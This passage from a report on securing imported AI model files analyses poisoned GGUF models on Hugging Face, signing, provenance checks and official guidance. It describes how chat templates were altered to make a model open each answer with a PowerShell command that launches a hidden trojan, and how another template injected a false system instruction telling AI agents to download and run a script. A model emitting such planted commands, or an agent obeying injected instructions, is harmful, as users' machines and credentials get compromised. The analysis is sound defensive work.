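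Two of the five models came from an account called Mir2k. Both were "uncensored", meaning that somebody had altered them to refuse fewer requests. A GGUF file starts with a header and metadata, including the chat template, followed by the weights. Programs such as llama.cpp read only the parts that the header lists and ignore anything after the weights, which is where Mir2k put a Windows trojan. The chat template contained an instruction to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If a user copied this line into PowerShell, it would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. The trojan could steal browser passwords, record the keyboard and webcam, and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

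Mir2k did not include both parts from the start, as KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German report, describes:

| Date | Event | Contents of a file downloaded then |
|---|---|---|
| 22 and 24 November | Mir2k uploads the models with clean chat templates | Trojan without the trigger |
| 26 November | Mir2k replaces both templates | Trojan and trigger |
| By 29 November | Hugging Face has disabled the repositories | No download possible |

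Pinning to a commit from 22 or 24 November would have prevented the attack as Mir2k designed it. Those commits did not contain the trigger, so the model would have answered normally and loading the file would not have started the trojan.

Pinning would also have kept the trojan on their disks. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that Mir2k changed the templates twice on 26 November. The first version of the PowerShell line looked for the model in the Downloads folder, and the second searched the user's whole profile for the largest GGUF file. The second version could therefore find a copy from 22 November as easily as a new one. An attacker would only have to get the line to the user some other way, perhaps as forum advice on fixing an error.

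If Acme had reviewed the early version, the reviewer might have read the template, found nothing wrong and approved the model. Acme would then have signed a file containing a trojan and distributed it from its own storage.

Checking the model's origin would have been more useful. Mir2k was a new account that had also created 12 empty repositories named after models people were expecting, such as `Qwen4-27B`. It would not have been on Acme's list of publishers, so the gate would have quarantined both versions, even if Mir2k had validly signed them.

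The reviewer would then have needed a test that covers more than the weights, because the trojan lay outside them. Comparing the weights with those of a known model, as Cisco's kit does, would not have revealed it, and neither would the tensor-by-tensor comparison that Liu and Tsai used. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus programs and pickle scanners gave no warning about the files. A simple way to find the trojan is to calculate from the header where the last tensor ends and check whether the file continues past that point. Düzgün published a free tool that does this and can rebuild the file without the extra data. The loader for safetensors, the format that many publishers use for full-size weights, automatically rejects files with extra data after the last tensor.

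### One digest under several names

The other three malicious models came from the account timdedid and targeted AI agents. When the user's latest message contained "What is", the chat template inserted a false system instruction for any agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown. Using an early commit would have protected users only if that commit had a clean template, and there is no report of one.

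These three files were identical byte for byte, and a copy was also available on Ollama, another site that distributes models. KIberblick confirmed this without downloading the model, by comparing the SHA-256 digest in Ollama's list of the model's files with the one Malspark had published. On 29 November, after Hugging Face had disabled its copies, the Ollama copy was still available and showed 173 downloads.

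A company that had blocked the three repository names or their commit hashes would have missed the Ollama copy. All four copies had the same file digest, so an import gate should check the digest of each newly requested file against those of rejected files, whichever site the file comes from.

### The incidents side by side

The table assumes a gate with Acme's policy and employees who cannot avoid it.

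| Incident (2026) | Result of checking signer, repository and commit | Effect of pinning an earlier version | What else could have revealed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Privacy Filter, May | Quarantined, no listed publisher | None, because the harmful command came from another site | A link from OpenAI's website, or a look at `loader.py` |
| TanStack, May | Admitted, everything as expected | Kept out the malicious versions until the next update | The failed build run, or an independent rebuild |
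| Red Hat, June | Rejected, wrong branch | Kept out the malicious versions until the next update | The entry in the transparency log |
| Hugging Face break-in, July | Signed models confirmed, unsigned models quarantined | Let users confirm files they already knew | Copies or digests from before the break-in |
| Mir2k, November | Quarantined, no listed publisher | Kept out the trigger but let in the trojan | Data after the last tensor |
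| timdedid, November | Quarantined, no listed publisher | None known | Reading the chat template, or the file's digest |

Acme's rule that unknown publishers go to quarantine decided the outcome for the three attacks with malicious models, and no signature had to fail for it to apply. A company that already allowed downloads only from a short list of accounts would have had much the same protection without checking signatures. The signed record itself made the difference for Red Hat's packages, and it could have done so for Hugging Face's users if more publishers signed.

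Six incidents are too few to estimate how often an origin check works, and they are not a random sample. Which attacks get reported depends on what people's tools look for. HiddenLayer and BoostSecurity sell security products, so they have a commercial reason to publicise attacks. The Malspark scan is less selective because it covered every public model, but it looked for malicious templates and hidden data in files, so it would not have found a backdoor in the weights. It also could not count repositories that Hugging Face had already removed.

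Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models that gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer and appear to have gone unnoticed for more than eight months. The researcher who found them thought they looked more like a test of a new technique than a real campaign. Counting such uploads as attacks would overstate the threat, although any count also misses malicious models that no one has discovered.

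The sample is also biased against signing. When an origin check rejects an altered file, the company may treat it as a failed download and publish nothing, whereas an attack that gets past the check with valid provenance gets reported. The two cases with valid provenance come from npm, where signed records are common enough that attackers encounter them. Most model importers do not ask for a signature, so attackers have little reason yet to steal a model publisher's signing credential.

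## What practitioners and official guidance say about signing and checking

Software companies have signed their products for decades, so their experience suggests what might happen if more publishers signed models. Interviews suggest that many companies sign the software they release but rarely check signatures on software they get from others. Governments recommend checking third-party models, but few of their rules are binding, and none seems to require a signature.

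### Signed but not checked

The most detailed evidence comes from *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (Kalu, Singla and colleagues, 2024), which is based on interviews with 18 security practitioners at 13 organisations. They worked on ordinary software such as cloud services, security tools and firmware.

| Practice | Practitioners, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Sign the finished product | 18 |
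| Sign the output of builds | 14 |
| Consider signatures when choosing outside components | 3 |
| Verify signatures on outside components | 3 |
| Verify the build's signature before deployment | 2 |

One practitioner, whose team signs its commits, said that if somebody stopped signing, "I don't think much would really happen". Another, whose company signs the container images it sells, did not know of any customer who verified them. Practitioners who checked third-party signatures mostly did so for commercial products, because they found that open-source projects rarely sign.

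Most of the practitioners relied on other methods, such as scanning outside code, rebuilding it from source or keeping internal copies. Six described a team reviewing an outside component and then signing off on it. One said the team had no signature from the component's author, so it signed a report of its own scans. Acme's reviewers do much the same when they approve an unsigned model, so this part of an import gate is already familiar to some companies.

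The sample is small and probably biased towards people who favour signing. Kalu and colleagues started with organisers of KubeCon, a cloud software conference, and then found others through personal recommendations. Many participants contribute to supply-chain security projects. If only three of them verify outside signatures, the share among ordinary companies is probably lower.

### Keys, tools and responsibility

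Key management was the most common complaint, raised by 10 of the 18 practitioners, who had trouble protecting private keys and getting public keys to users. Several suggested Sigstore as a solution.

*Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines how well Sigstore works in practice, using interviews with 17 practitioners, 13 of whom worked at organisations that used it. The participants' roles and years of experience match those in the earlier study almost exactly, so the two papers seem to draw on the same interviews and are not independent evidence.

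Eight of the 17 participants praised Sigstore's ease of use. Six complained about the transparency log, mainly because it is public, six about speed or limits on the number of signatures, and six about the documentation. Signature limits would matter less for models, because a publisher with a few releases a month would never reach a limit that might affect a company signing hundreds of container images a day. Privacy could matter more, because if Acme recorded its signed internal approvals in the public log, outsiders could see when it approved something and under which identity. A private key or a private copy of Sigstore would avoid this, but only two participants had managed to set up their own copy.

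Only one of the practitioners mentioned monitoring the log, and they complained about the effort. This is a serious gap, since publishers can detect a stolen credential through the log only if they watch it. Model publishers could probably automate the check, since they sign rarely and an unexpected entry would stand out.

Responsibility for verification is also often unclear. One practitioner in the first study had spoken to three teams that day and found three different signing processes. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a September 2025 meeting of 10 practitioners from eight organisations. At their organisations, developers usually chose outside components themselves, and security teams stepped in only after a scanner flagged a concern. Participants were also unsure how to apply the SLSA levels. They found provenance hard to verify at scale because there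 were many records, spread over several systems, for files that stay in use for years.

A large application may contain thousands of software packages, but a company might run a few dozen outside models, so one team could keep a list of the models' expected signers, as Acme's security team does. The harder problem is that most models have no signature to check.

### What people who use models look for

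*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, whose counts of signed commits appear earlier, also includes interviews with 12 Hugging Face users. Almost all valued a model's popularity, which some took as a sign that the community trusted it. By "provenance" they meant details of the dataset, the model's structure and the training logs, not a signature. Ten complained about missing information and nine about models that performed worse than claimed. Only three raised security or privacy concerns.

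Those interviews are several years old, but a newer survey had similar results. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them in GitHub projects, and asked how respondents verify the base model that another model derives from.

| Method | Publishers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| The hub's tags and model cards | 60.0% | 40.0% |
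| Academic papers | 56.0% | 34.7% |
| The organisation's reputation | 48.0% | 24.2% |
| Manual audit or inspection of the weights | 24.0% | 14.7% |

An attacker can copy a model card and link to a genuine paper, as the people behind the fake Privacy Filter did. The most common methods therefore give little protection against impersonation. Only about 7% of invited publishers and 5% of invited users replied to the survey, and people may overstate how careful they are.

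Among their top three risks, 42.1% of users named models that perform worse than claimed, and 18.9% named security flaws in weights or code. This may explain why so few people ask for signatures, since a developer cannot judge the quality of heron-8b from its signature. Publishers might find more demand if they also signed their benchmark results, which the Coalition for Secure AI would class as a property claim.

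Publishers are also short of time, and 64.1% of those surveyed said that deadlines often or always kept them from documenting a model fully. In the same survey, 60% of publishers and 34.7% of users expected resistance to a mandatory standard format for listing a model's components. Respondents objected mainly to the extra work, which is an argument for signing models automatically at upload, as in Kaggle's experiment.

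*S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (Rahman, Acar et al., 2025) reports on a meeting of 12 practitioners from nine companies. One participant said that verifying whether a downloaded model really came from its claimed author was an open problem. The group also asked which files a model's hash should cover, and how anyone could know that a copy of Llama on Hugging Face was really Llama. Signed manifests have since provided a good way to specify the files, but they can confirm that a copy is really Llama only if Meta signs the manifest.

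A year later, participants at the 2025 summit still found it hard to choose outside models they could trust. According to Rahman and colleagues, they often relied on agreements with companies and on internal checks, and also considered legal approval and where their data would be stored. An agreement helps with a commercial supplier, but a company that downloads an open model usually has no such agreement to enforce.

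### What public bodies ask for

Two US documents from 2024 deal directly with imported models. One of them, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the standards agency NIST, recommends that organisations verify a model's integrity and provenance before using it. It also recommends that developers provide hashes or digital signatures for their models. A publisher could therefore follow the second recommendation by posting SHA-256 digests without a signature.

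*Deploying AI Systems Securely* comes from the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends using digital signatures and checksums to confirm where each component came from and that it is intact. It also advises organisations to inspect imported models in a secure area before running them, which is close to what Acme's gate does. Both documents are voluntary.

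The binding rules are more general. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to take due care that outside components do not weaken their products' security. It probably covers a model built into a product, but it lets the manufacturer choose the method. It would not cover a company that runs heron-8b only for its own staff, because that company is not selling a product. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against tampering with pre-trained components, but it does not prescribe signatures either.

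| Document | Signatures, digests and provenance | Pinned versions | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's 2024 practices for generative AI | Recommends checking integrity and provenance, and publishing hashes or signatures | No specific requirement | Nobody |
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Recommends signatures and checksums | Recommends version control for models | Nobody |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Requires due care with components, by any suitable method | No specific requirement | Manufacturers of covered products sold in the EU |
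| AI Act | Requires protection against tampered pre-trained components, where appropriate | No specific requirement | Providers of high-risk AI systems, once the rules apply |

An importer could therefore comply with all four and still download models by name, provided it had some other way of checking them.

### The US attempt to require provenance

The US government came closer to requiring provenance for the software it buys. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026), a report on a meeting with 12 staff from six federal agencies, traces the history. Under a 2021 executive order, suppliers had to provide a list of their software's components, called a software bill of materials. Later they also had to fill in a form stating that they followed secure development practices. One participant compared the form to a kitchen inspection, since a clean kitchen can still produce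 dangerous food.

In January 2025, Executive Order 14144 called for technical evidence that a computer could check, including provenance. Executive Order 14306 withdrew that requirement five months later. In January 2026, the White House budget office rescinded the memorandum behind the form, and each agency can now decide whether to ask for it.

Agency staff told Hamer and colleagues that some vendors supplied only partial component lists or claimed they could not produce one at all. Vendors argued that agencies could not force them without a direct government requirement, and staff worried that asking for more than the rules allowed could lead to lawsuits. One participant had succeeded by using the agency's size as leverage, which smaller agencies cannot do. Vendors would probably raise the same objections to a request for signed origin records, which would be harder for many of them to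 meet because they did not make the models in their products.

It is less clear whether rules change signing habits. In the first interview study, practitioners mostly said that regulations had pushed their companies towards component lists but had no direct effect on signing. In the Sigstore study, four participants said that standards or regulations had influenced their move to Sigstore. These answers are compatible if rules affect which tool a company chooses more than whether it signs. All 18 practitioners in the first study also described a past security failure or flaw, but only one said it had changed how the company signed.

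### What practitioners cannot yet do

A company that wants to follow NIST's recommendation can check integrity today by pinning a hub commit and comparing digests, but it often can't check provenance because few publishers supply a signed record with a source commit.

The recommendations also leave out how a company should learn which signer identity to expect. There seems to be no official list of model publishers' identities, so each importer has to find them separately.

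Participants at the 2025 summit wanted large platforms such as Google or GitHub to publish vetted sets of open-source libraries, so that small teams would not have to assess each library. A similar list for models could give each publisher's signer identity and the digests of its releases. Importers would have to trust whoever maintained the list, and an attacker who altered it could mislead all of them at once. Importers could reduce this risk by comparing the list with the publisher's own website and keeping a dated copy.

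### What procurement rules could change

Procurement rules have no direct hold over a volunteer who uploads a free model. They can reach companies that sell products built on such models. Suppose Acme buys a customer-service program that contains a compressed copy of heron-8b. The contract could require the seller to:

- sign a manifest of the exact model files it delivers, using an identity named in the contract
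- give the repository, hub commit and digests of the original model
- verify the original publisher's signature where there is one, and keep the result
- tell Acme before changing the model or the signer identity

A seller could meet these terms with existing tools. Demanding a complete build record at SLSA's highest level would be premature, since few model publishers could supply one and the seller may have no influence over them. When two products are otherwise similar, a buyer could instead prefer the one whose model has a signed source commit. This would give publishers a commercial reason to sign their commits without excluding most of the market.

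The contract should also say who checks the signature on delivery and what happens if the check fails. Otherwise the seller may sign every file as required while Acme installs them without checking the signatures. Before the product goes live, the seller could deliver a copy with one altered file to test whether Acme's gate rejects it.
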